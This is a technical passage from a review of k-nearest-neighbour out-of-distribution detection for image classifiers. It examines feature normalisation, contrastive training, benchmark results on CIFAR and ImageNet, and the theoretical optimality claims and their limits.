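That explanation seems incomplete. If every training vector had length 10, an OOD vector of length 2 would be at least 8 away from all of them, and a raw search would flag it easily. The raw search probably fails only when some training vectors are short too. If k of them also have length 2, the OOD vector is within 4 of each, whatever their directions, and so is closer to the training set than the ID image, whose distance is 5.2. With k = 1,000 and 1.2 million training images, it would be enough for one training image in 1,200 to have a short vector. This account fits Müller and Hein's finding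 that feature lengths in several ImageNet networks varied strongly both within and between classes. Once all vectors are scaled to length one, the ID image's distance falls to 0.52, while an OOD vector at right angles to the training vectors is 1.41 away.

On ImageNet, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%. Without it, FPR95 must have been about 99.5%, slightly worse than random scores, which would accept 95% of OOD images.

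This figure comes from a network trained with the contrastive loss described below. The loss uses only the directions of vectors, so training gives their lengths no definite meaning, but those lengths still affect the distances in a search without normalisation. Müller and Hein later saw a similarly large change in the Mahalanobis score on a contrastively trained ResNet-50. Normalising its features cut FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly below the 47.0% of the KNN detector in the same test, so normalisation mattered far more for this network than the choice between class means and nearest neighbours. On a ResNet-50 without contrastive training, normalisation made the Mahalanobis score slightly worse, raising FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. Across 44 networks, it lowered the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalisation therefore usually helps, but a gain of 61 points is exceptional.

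Normalising discards the length of each feature vector. Where ID features are reliably longer than OOD features, length alone would help to separate them. Müller and Hein found that this difference doesn't always hold, and that OOD vectors can be longer than ID ones in some networks.

### What supervised contrastive training adds

Cross-entropy only requires each image to fall on the correct side of the boundaries between classes. Two trucks can both be classified correctly while their features remain far apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) proposed a loss that compares the images with each other in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

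Training takes a batch of images and makes two randomly altered copies of each. The network, or encoder, turns every copy into a feature vector, which the method scales to length one. A small additional network called the projection head then maps the vector to 128 numbers, and the method scales the result to length one again. Let vᵢ be the projected vector of copy i, and let P(i) be the set of all other copies in the batch with the same class label. The loss for copy i is

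$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(v_i\cdot v_a/\tau)}$$

The product vᵢ·vₚ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in cosine, and Sun and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose the batch for a truck image contains one other truck, at a cosine of 0.9, and two images from other classes, at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing these cosines by 0.1 and taking exponentials gives about 8,103, 148 and 7. The loss is −log(8,103/8,258), or 0.02. If the other truck were at a cosine of only 0.5, the loss would be 0.72. Training therefore turns vectors of the same class towards each other and away from the rest. Khosla and colleagues showed that the pairs that are still badly placed contribute most to the update.

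Afterwards they discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train an ordinary linear classifier on its features, which the detector can then search. Training suits the search well because the loss and the k-NN distance both depend on angles. But the loss is computed on the head's 128-number output, while the search uses the larger vector that the head takes as input. Sun and colleagues tried searching both and got better results with the larger vector on all four of their ImageNet test sets. They suggest that its 2,048 entries preserve more information.

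On CIFAR-10, changing the training loss from cross-entropy to contrastive lowered the KNN detector's average FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the tighter, better separated classes seen in plots of the features, although later work disputes that compact features are always good for detection. They also trained the contrastive network for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the cross-entropy network, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The contrastive network was better at classification too, with 95.07% accuracy compared with 94.21%.

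### The CIFAR-10 results

The main test used a ResNet-18 and five sets of OOD images. LSUN and iSUN, like Places365, consist of scene photographs. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The Energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Unlike the maximum softmax probability (MSP), it rises when all logits rise by the same amount. SSD+ applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features.

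| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.66 | 45.21 | 54.57 | 66.45 | 62.46 | 57.67 |
| Energy | 54.41 | 10.19 | 27.52 | 55.23 | 42.77 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.24 | 67.73 | 6.02 | 23.21 | 83.50 | 37.94 |
| KNN | 27.97 | 18.50 | 24.68 | 26.74 | 47.84 | 29.15 |
| SSD+ | 1.51 | 6.09 | 33.60 | 12.98 | 28.41 | 16.52 |
| KNN+ | 2.42 | 1.78 | 20.06 | 8.09 | 23.02 | 11.07 |

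Sun and colleagues present the gap between KNN's 29.15% and the Mahalanobis distance's 37.94% as showing that nearest neighbours are better, but the results differ by dataset. The Mahalanobis score is better on SVHN, iSUN and Textures, where it averages 12.8% and KNN averages 26.5%. It loses overall because it accepts most of the images from LSUN and Places365, while KNN never fails so badly on this network.

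They also ran the Henze–Zirkler test on each class's features and rejected the hypothesis that the features follow a normal distribution. This counts against the assumption behind the Mahalanobis score, but it doesn't explain the results by itself. With thousands of images per class, the test can detect departures from normality too small to matter, and the score did very well on three of the five sets despite them.

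KNN beats Energy by nearly nine points of FPR95 but by only 1.5 points of AUROC, 94.55% against 93.05%. GODIN reached an FPR95 of 29.82%, almost the same as KNN's, but it requires its own training loss, whereas KNN works on a classifier that has already been trained.

The contrastive comparison is cleaner because KNN+ and SSD+ use the same network. KNN+ did better on every set except SVHN. It also did better with DenseNet-101, a network with a different design, averaging 12.16% against 16.21% for SSD+. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, both methods did much worse, but KNN+ was still ahead, at 37.27% against 43.44%.

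### The ImageNet results

For the larger test, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used OOD images from iNaturalist (living things), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. According to a copy of their code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, they used 10,000 images from each of the first three collections and all of Textures, after removing concepts that overlap with ImageNet's classes. The table again gives FPR95 in per cent. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

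| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 |
| ODIN | 47.66 | 60.15 | 67.89 | 50.23 | 56.48 |
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 55.80 | 87.43 |
| KNN | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 |
| SSD+ | 57.16 | 78.23 | 81.19 | 36.37 | 63.24 |
| KNN+ | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 |

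The paper's abstract leads with the 24.77-point reduction between the last two rows. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make a Gaussian cloud for each class less plausible. Both detectors use the same contrastively trained network, so this is a fair comparison of the two scores.

Most classifiers are trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and for them KNN's results are much less impressive. Its average of 54.68% is the best in its group by only about two points, and that lead depends on Textures, where KNN accepts 10.90% of the images and the next best detector in the group, ODIN, accepts 50.23%. (The four figures in KNN's row average 54.43%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) ODIN and Energy both beat KNN on each of the other three collections.

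Without Textures, KNN has a worse average FPR95 (68.9%) than Energy (60.0%), ODIN (58.6%) and even MSP, the simplest baseline (66.6%). KNN's AUROC averaged over all four collections is 84.37%, below ODIN's 85.41% and Energy's 86.17%, and MSP has a higher AUROC than KNN on every collection except Textures. A close-up of bark or fabric usually shows no object, so its features may point in a direction that no ImageNet class occupies, while plants and street scenes share much more with the training photographs.

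Contrastive training roughly halves KNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist and lowers it by about 19 or 20 points on SUN and Places, but makes the result on Textures slightly worse. Sun and colleagues report that KNN+ beats the best baseline by 18.01 points. That baseline is ODIN on the cross-entropy network, so the gain combines the effects of a new score and a new network. On the cross-entropy network, KNN leads ODIN by less than two points. Later figures from Müller and Hein suggest that much of the gain comes from the network. Using a contrastively trained ResNet-50 and other OOD collections, they measured 47.3% for Energy and 47.0% for KNN.

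Two further experiments produced better numbers. The first replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with cross-entropy. On the transformer's features, KNN averaged 38.0% and the Mahalanobis score 63.2%, with KNN ahead on all four collections. So features can suit the search even without a contrastive loss.

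The second experiment combined KNN+ with ReAct, which caps the value of each feature. OOD images can produce a few very high values even when their vectors are short overall, and these values can turn a vector towards a training class. Capping them lowered average FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%, with no change to the nearest-neighbour rule.

### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues considered ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. In the ImageNet experiments, the value they had chosen beforehand also gave the best FPR95 on the real OOD sets.

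The 2022 paper describes its detector as OOD-agnostic because the threshold depends only on ID data. The choice of k is less agnostic. The paper chooses k with the validation procedure from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which uses artificial outliers such as random noise, averages of two training images, pictures cut up and reassembled like a jigsaw, and images with shifted or inverted colours. The procedure uses no real OOD images, but it favours a k that works on obviously corrupted pictures, and the best k for detecting an unfamiliar animal could be different.

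The chosen k is 1% of a class in CIFAR-10 (50 neighbours), 40% in CIFAR-100 (200) and about a whole class in ImageNet (1,000). If an ImageNet test image's nearest neighbours all belong to one class, its k-NN distance is therefore roughly the distance to the far side of that class. This makes the ImageNet score less local than "nearest neighbour" suggests, and more like a distance to the class as a whole.

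Averaging the distances to all k neighbours, as DN2 did, performed about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. Sun and colleagues kept the k-th distance because it has a clearer theoretical interpretation, which they used to prove that the detector is optimal under certain assumptions.

### Storage and search time

Storing a 2,048-entry feature vector for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. To reduce this, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only a random sample of the images. With a 1% sample, they also reduced k from 1,000 to 10.

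| Detector | Stored images | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 100% | 54.68 | 84.37 | 10.31 |
| KNN | 1% | 54.32 | 84.59 | 7.04 |
| KNN+ | 100% | 38.47 | 90.91 | 10.47 |
| KNN+ | 1% | 39.18 | 90.55 | 7.04 |

Using the sample raises KNN+'s FPR95 by less than one point and does not worsen KNN's, because k shrinks along with the stored set. The distance to the 1,000th neighbour among 1.2 million images and the distance to the tenth among 12,000 both measure how far one must go to take in about 0.08% of the training data. The smaller sample gives a noisier estimate of nearly the same distance. It also reduces the storage to about 100 megabytes. Later researchers adopted the shortcut, and *MahaVar* (2026) runs the KNN detector on 1% of the training set throughout, with k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100.

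The times include running the network. MSP, which needs no search, took 7.04 milliseconds per image, so searching the complete ImageNet set added about 3.3 milliseconds and searching the 1% sample added no measurable time. The Mahalanobis score took 35.83 milliseconds and SSD+ took 28.31. Sun and colleagues searched with the software library Faiss, using an index that compares the test vector with every stored one. They note that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, but they did not need it for ImageNet.

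### Harder OOD images

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues used OOD images that are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10. Two of the sets, LSUN-FIX and ImageNet-FIX, contain photographs that their makers resized more carefully, so that a detector cannot identify them by traces of the resizing. The test also included CIFAR-100 and another version of ImageNet. All results are FPR95 in per cent for the contrastively trained network.

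| Detector | LSUN-FIX | ImageNet-FIX | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 29.86 | 32.26 | 45.62 | 45.50 |
| KNN+ | 21.52 | 25.92 | 29.92 | 38.83 |

KNN+ is better than SSD+ on all four sets, but its error rates are far above the 11.07% it averaged in the main test. It accepted 1.78% of the LSUN images in the main test but 21.52% of the carefully resized ones here. The two LSUN sets differ in cropping and scaling, so a low error on one version of a dataset can depend heavily on image processing.

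CIFAR-100, which shares its source and style with the training images, is the hardest of the four. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the best detector in the paper also accepts 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images.

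## The optimality proof and the assumption it rests on

Sun and colleagues also prove that their detector makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier, given an estimate of how densely ID features are packed and an assumption about where OOD features lie. The assumption excludes OOD inputs whose features resemble those of the training data, so the proof is compatible with their best detector accepting more than a third of CIFAR-100 images.

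### From distance to density

A probability density measures how concentrated data are around a point. We can estimate it by dividing the share of the training data in a small region around the point by the region's volume. The k-NN method fixes the share at k/n by widening a ball around the test vector z until it holds k of the n training vectors. The ball's radius is then the k-NN distance r.

Normalised feature vectors with m entries all lie on the surface of a sphere. That surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of the Earth has two. A small patch of radius r has an area of about c·r^(m−1), where c depends only on m, so the estimated density is

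$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r^{\,m-1}}$$

On an ordinary sphere, m is 3 and c is π. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, a distance of 0.05 gives an estimated density of 0.127, and a distance of 0.1 gives 0.032, a quarter as much. With 512 features, increasing the distance by 1% divides the estimate by about 160.

Since k, c and n are the same for every test input, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Accepting inputs whose density is at least t is therefore the same as accepting those whose distance is at most

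$$\left(\frac{k}{c\,n\,t}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

The area formula treats the patch as flat, which is inaccurate for wide patches, but the true area also grows with r and would give the same order of the estimates. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses k − 1 in the numerator, which makes the estimate correct on average when the density is constant inside the ball. This multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it does not affect the order either.

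### Theorem 6.1

Suppose a fraction ε of test inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features z is ID is

$$P(\text{ID}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

The optimal rule accepts the input when this probability is at least some level β, which reflects how costly a missed OOD input is compared with a false alarm. The training data provide an estimate of the ID density. Nothing provides the OOD density, so Sun and colleagues assume that it has a constant value ĉ₀ wherever the estimated ID density is below a cutoff t, and is zero everywhere else. They set the cutoff at

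$$t=\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Theorem 6.1 states that if the detector's threshold is λ = −(k/(c n t))^(1/(m−1)), then

$$\mathbf 1\{-r_k(z)\ge\lambda\}=\mathbf 1\{\hat P(\text{ID}\mid z)\ge\beta\}$$

1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The KNN detector accepts exactly the inputs that Bayes' rule would accept if the estimated densities were correct.

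The proof has two cases. Where the estimated ID density is at least t, the assumed OOD density is zero, so the probability of being ID is 1 and Bayes' rule accepts. Where the ID density is below t, the OOD density is ĉ₀. Then P̂(ID | z) ≥ β would require p̂ᵢₙ(z) ≥ t, which is false, so Bayes' rule rejects. The rule therefore accepts exactly where the estimated ID density is at least t, which is equivalent to setting a limit on r.

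If one test input in ten is OOD and β is 0.5, the cutoff is ĉ₀/9. An input can be classified as ID when its ID density is one ninth of its OOD density, because ID inputs are nine times as common. Raising β to 0.9 increases the cutoff to ĉ₀.

In practice, nobody knows ε or ĉ₀, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. The theorem still applies, because for any threshold and any ε, some β makes the equation hold. For the same reason, it gives no basis for choosing one threshold over another.

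### What the assumption excludes

In the theorem, the cutoff t marks both where OOD features stop and where the detector starts to accept. According to the paper's appendix, the cutoff is "chosen to satisfy the theorem". Because the two boundaries coincide, no OOD input can land where the detector accepts, and the theoretical false positive rate is zero at every threshold. In the paper's main experiments, KNN and KNN+ had false positive rates between 1.78% and 78.15%, depending on the OOD images.

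Sun and colleagues say they have no prior information about OOD data, so they assume it is equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID regions. They present the theory as a complement to experiments, which can cover only a finite collection of OOD datasets. Not knowing which images will arrive is a good reason not to favour some over others, but the assumption is about features, and where an unfamiliar image lands among them depends on the network. The assumption also excludes, by definition, OOD images whose features fall inside the dense ID regions.

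A weaker assumption is enough to justify ranking inputs by density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best ranking orders inputs by the ratio of OOD density to ID density. If the OOD density is the same everywhere, including among the training features, that ratio falls as the ID density rises, so ranking by ID density gives the highest achievable AUROC. This version allows some overlap between ID and OOD features, so this maximum may be well below 100%.

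Järve and colleagues also show that density depends on the space in which one measures it. Suppose two points on a line have densities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a transformation stretches the line tenfold around the first point but not around the second. The densities become 0.04 and 0.1, so the second point now has the higher density. Similarly, OOD data that are uniform in one layer of a network will generally not be uniform in another layer, or after normalisation. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation can always make the OOD data uniform, but leave the question to future work.

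Their experiments suggest that a more elaborate density estimate would not by itself remove the errors. They trained a diffusion model on the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 and used it to compute densities. AUROC was 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 73.1% with the datasets swapped. These figures don't separate the error due to feature overlap from the error due to the density model.

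### Inputs with the same features

If two inputs have the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. This holds for any distance, any k and any amount of training data. Li and colleagues point out that it also holds for scores based on logits, because the network computes the logits from the penultimate features.

Overlap is usually partial, so suppose that a share q of OOD inputs has features distributed exactly like ID features. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must also accept 95% of that share, even if it rejects all other OOD inputs:

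$$\text{FPR95}\ge 0.95\,q$$

For AUROC, let s be the score of a random ID input and s′ that of a random OOD input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ties as one half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s>s')+\tfrac12P(s=s')$$

With probability q, the OOD input comes from the overlapping share. Both scores are then independent draws from the same distribution, and this expression equals one half. For the other pairs it is at most 1. Therefore

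$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac q2+(1-q)=1-\frac q2$$

With q = 30%, FPR95 is at least 28.5% and AUROC at most 85%.

The bounds also give a maximum overlap for any measured result. KNN+ accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images, so at most 41% of all CIFAR-100 images (0.3883/0.95) can overlap in this way. The true figure could be much lower, because a detector can also wrongly accept inputs whose features differ from the training features.

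Results can be worse than the bounds suggest. If OOD features cluster in the densest part of a class, they score higher than most ID features and AUROC can fall below 50%. This happened on a small scale in the two-feature example, where the dog scored as more typical than the new truck.

Overlap does not necessarily make the k-NN distance the wrong score. Suppose that a share q of the OOD features follows the ID distribution and the rest are uniform with density c₀. The ratio of OOD to ID density is then

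$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}=q+\frac{(1-q)\,c_0}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

which still falls as the ID density rises. Ranking by density remains optimal, and its AUROC still cannot exceed 1 − q/2. Optimality means that no other rule using the same features does better, but all of them may do badly.

Fang and colleagues also proved a broader limit for methods that learn only from ID data. If the ID and OOD distributions can overlap, no such method is guaranteed to approach the best available detector's error rate or AUROC. They conclude that we should not expect any detector to work universally.

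Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the overlap does not fully solve this problem if ID and OOD data can still come arbitrarily close. If a fraction α of test inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all such distributions. With α = 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

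Reliable detection is provably possible when every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example, which is a k-NN rule with k = 1. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and with enough training data it accepts nearly all ID inputs. If the ID data also fit within a region of known size, a single bound on the amount of training data needed holds for all such distributions. Normalised features always meet this condition because they are never more than 2 apart. But the gap must exist in feature space, so the network must already have separated ID from OOD inputs.

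Small deliberate changes to an image can also produce ID-like feature scores, as Fort (2022) showed in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*.

### A mushroom that differs only in colour

An invented example shows how both a pixel search and a feature search can miss an obvious difference. A classifier tells two edible species of mushroom apart by their shape. Each picture is 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across the training set. One number records the colour of the cap, and the rest describe shape. A poisonous species comes in the same shapes as the edible ones, but its colour value is 3 higher on average.

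Anyone who knew to check the colour could easily detect the out-of-distribution inputs, since using the colour value alone as a score gives an AUROC of about 98% and an FPR95 of about 9%.

A search over the raw numbers hardly notices it. As in the earlier example with normally distributed coordinates, the squared distance between an edible test mushroom x and a random training mushroom y averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157. For a poisonous mushroom x′ the average is

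$$E\lVert x'-y\rVert^2=2\times3{,}072+3^2=6{,}153$$

The increase of 9 is tiny compared with the spread of 157. Scoring by distance to one random training image would give an AUROC of about 52%. Using the closest of many training images does not help much, because random differences in shape still dominate the distance.

Now suppose that the classifier's features depend only on shape. Changing the colour then doesn't change the feature distance, and the poisonous mushrooms have the same feature distribution as the edible ones. This is the case q = 1, so AUROC is 50% and FPR95 is 95%. A distance on the raw numbers could still separate the two kinds by giving colour more weight, but no distance in feature space can, because the features contain no information about colour.

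Training would plausibly produce such features, because a network does not lower its cross-entropy loss by representing properties unrelated to its labels. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that regularisation discourages the network from using capacity on these properties, and they derive the effect for a linear model. In the mushroom example, a linear classifier cannot lower its expected loss by giving colour any weight. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would then remove any weight colour had at the start. If it shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, less than 1% of the original weight is left after 5,000 steps.

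In a real network, the colour information may become faint rather than disappear. Yang, Kar and colleagues show that if the part of a feature vector outside the main class-separating directions has an average squared length of at most τ², for both ID and OOD inputs, it adds at most 4τ² on average to the squared distance between two vectors. With τ² = 0.01, the bound is 0.04, whereas the squared distance between normalised ResNet features can be as large as 2. Ordinary differences within a class could easily hide a faint difference in colour.

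### How accurate the density estimate is

Theorem 6.1 compares the detector with a Bayes rule that uses estimated densities. To link it to the true densities, Sun and colleagues cite a convergence rate from Zhao and Lai. Applied to features on a sphere, it is

$$E\,|\hat p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{in}}|\;\lesssim\;\left(\frac kn\right)^{\frac1{m-1}}+\frac1{\sqrt k}$$

The sign ≲ means "at most some constant times". The first term reflects the width of the ball, because the estimate is an average over the whole ball and is accurate only if the density changes little across it. The second term reflects chance in which training points fall inside the ball, and a larger k reduces it.

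In many dimensions, the ball has to be very wide. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates this with 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of length 0.996 to contain ten of the points on average, so these neighbours are spread over nearly the full width of the space.

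The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, which makes the second term 0.14. The first term depends on how many dimensions the features really occupy.

| Dimensions | First term |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 511 | 0.99 |

At 511 dimensions, the first term is still close to 1. Halving it with k fixed at 50 would take about 3 × 10¹⁵⁸ training images. A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem, because Zhao and Lai also prove that no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For 50,000 images and 511 dimensions, that expression is 0.98.

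The rate's conditions also suit OOD detection poorly. Zhao and Lai assume that the density stays above some positive minimum throughout a bounded region and is zero outside it. They average the error over that region, so the result does not cover inputs outside it, where one hopes to find OOD features. They show that if the density instead fades gradually towards zero, as a normal distribution does, the estimate becomes unreliable in the tails. Sun and colleagues also write the rate in a notation that means the error shrinks faster than the expression above, but Zhao and Lai prove only that the error is at most a constant multiple of that expression.

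So we can conclude little about the detector from the guarantee unless the features occupy far fewer than 511 dimensions. They probably do, since training favours the directions that separate the classes, and ten classes need at most nine. The detector also depends only on the order of the densities, which may be right even when the values are badly wrong. But having fewer dimensions can also be a disadvantage. In the mushroom example, the features have few dimensions partly because the network discarded colour.

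### Searching a learned subspace

Ghosal, Sun and Li, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, address the dimension problem with a method called subspace nearest neighbours, which requires training the classifier differently. An ordinary classifier computes a class score by multiplying each of the m features by its weight for that class and adding all the products. The new method adds only the s largest products. If the products are 3, 1, −2 and 0.5, the ordinary score is 2.5, while the score with s = 2 is 4. The method selects the products separately for each image and each class, so the score for "dog" can rely on different features from the score for "bird".

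Their theorem concerns the gap between the average density in regions where ID data are dense and in regions where they are sparse. Let Δ(m) be the true gap with m features and Δ̂(m) the gap according to the k-NN estimate. Then

$$\hat\Delta(m)\ge\Delta(m)-O\!\left(\left(\frac kn\right)^{\frac1m}+\frac1{\sqrt k}\right)$$

Reducing the number of features, m, shrinks the error term, but it may also shrink the true gap by discarding information that separates ID from OOD inputs. Ghosal and colleagues therefore expect an intermediate m to work best.

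The theorem supports the method less than it seems to. In the proof in a 2023 version of the same paper, both averages are over ID data, so the theorem compares typical ID inputs with rare ones and does not involve OOD inputs. The proof also divides the estimation error by the share of ID data in the smaller region. If 5% of ID data lie in the sparse region, this multiplies the error by 20, a factor that the O(…) notation omits.

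The change in the first error term is too small to explain the method's success either. The main experiments used a DenseNet-101 with 342 features, kept a quarter of them for each class score, and set k to 20. Going from 342 dimensions to 85 lowers the term only from 0.98 to 0.91. Moreover, although training with selected features may concentrate the information in fewer of them, the detector still searches the complete normalised feature vector, with all 342 dimensions.

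The measured gains are still substantial. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the new method lowered average FPR95 over six OOD collections from 47.21% for the ordinary KNN detector to 31.25%, and classification accuracy rose slightly, from 75.14% to 75.59%. Training took less time than usual because each update changes only the weights of the selected features. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images fell from 58.34% to 50.10%. The Energy score reached 50.64% on the same task without special training, so on these harder images the new method mainly brought KNN level with Energy.

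Selecting relevant features accounts for much of the improvement. In the CIFAR-100 test, choosing the same number of features at random gave an FPR95 of 42.21%, and choosing the least relevant ones gave 63.96%. Ghosal and colleagues also tried keeping between 5% and 75% of the features. Keeping 25% worked best and keeping 5% was clearly worse, although every setting they tried beat the ordinary KNN detector.

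"Relevant" here means useful for recognising the known classes. Favouring such features can make distances less noisy, but it does nothing to make the network learn what distinguishes an unknown class. In the mushroom example, colour contributes nothing to either class score, so the poisonous species would still go undetected.

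## Results on later and harder benchmarks

In later benchmarks, the KNN detector ranks near the top for classifiers with few classes, but well down the list for ImageNet classifiers on the harder images. Much of this evidence comes from the OpenOOD benchmark, which runs many detectors on the same networks and test images.

### How OpenOOD grades its images

The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), classed collections as far if their style obviously differed from that of the training set, and as near otherwise. Zhang and colleagues kept the two groups in version 1.5 but sorted the ImageNet collections into them by difficulty.

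When CIFAR-10 is the training set, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For ImageNet, the near group consists of SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. The far group for ImageNet contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that most collections in earlier papers would belong in a far group. They left out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because visible artefacts in those images make detection trivial.

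OpenOOD is more lenient than the 2022 experiments in one respect, because it tunes detectors on real OOD images. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. One of the two near-OOD collections also comes from Tiny ImageNet, so the tuning may slightly favour that collection.

Other papers divide near-OOD from far-OOD datasets differently. *MM++* (2026) puts NINCO in its far group. Its near group includes ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain newly collected, corrupted and restyled images of ImageNet's own classes. OpenOOD counts all three as ID, so a detector that accepts these images as ID scores higher on OpenOOD and lower on the *MM++* benchmark. Near-OOD scores from different papers are comparable only if their near-OOD groups contain the same datasets.

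### The CIFAR scores

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists the KNN detector alongside five others and two versions of the paper's own method. SHE compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class. All figures are AUROC percentages.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
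| KNN | 90.6 | 80.2 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 80.9 | 91.2 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 58.7 | 89.7 | 69.4 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 79.9 | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| SHE | 81.5 | 79.0 | 85.3 | 76.9 |
| Keenan and colleagues, one image at a time | 86.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Keenan and colleagues, all images together | 85.2 | 76.9 | 93.9 | 86.2 |

KNN has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD score is slightly below those of MSP and Energy, which need no stored training data.

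The scores for the six existing detectors match those of Zhang and colleagues apart from rounding, so Keenan and colleagues probably reprinted them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) openly takes its comparison figures from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard. When the same KNN score appears in several recent papers, it may therefore have been measured only once.

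Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects the prediction for every image. An image is suspicious if its predictions do not rise and fall together with those of trusted images. The version that processes all test images together turns these patterns into a map and measures the distance to the ten nearest trusted images, so it is still a nearest-neighbour method, but it does not search penultimate features. It beats KNN on far images but scores 5.4 and 3.3 points lower on near ones, so avoiding the feature vector did not make the hard cases easier. It is also slow, at about 120 milliseconds per image for a similar network.

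### The ImageNet scores

The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of KNN and the best of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues applied to ordinary trained classifiers. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet and uses the same OOD images. MLS uses the largest logit as the score, and TempScale divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax. RMDS subtracts a distance to the training set as a whole from the Mahalanobis distance. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ASH removes many of the penultimate-layer values and adjusts the rest before computing a score from the logits.

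| Training set | KNN, near | Best, near | KNN, far | Best, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 90.6 (KNN) | 93.0 | 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 81.1 (MLS) | 82.4 | 82.9 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.6 | 83.7 (TempScale) | 93.2 | 93.9 (ASH) |
| ImageNet | 71.1 | 78.2 (ASH) | 90.2 | 95.7 (ASH) |

On the full ImageNet, KNN ranks seventh of 19 detectors for far images and fifteenth for near ones. Even MSP reaches 76.0% on the near images.

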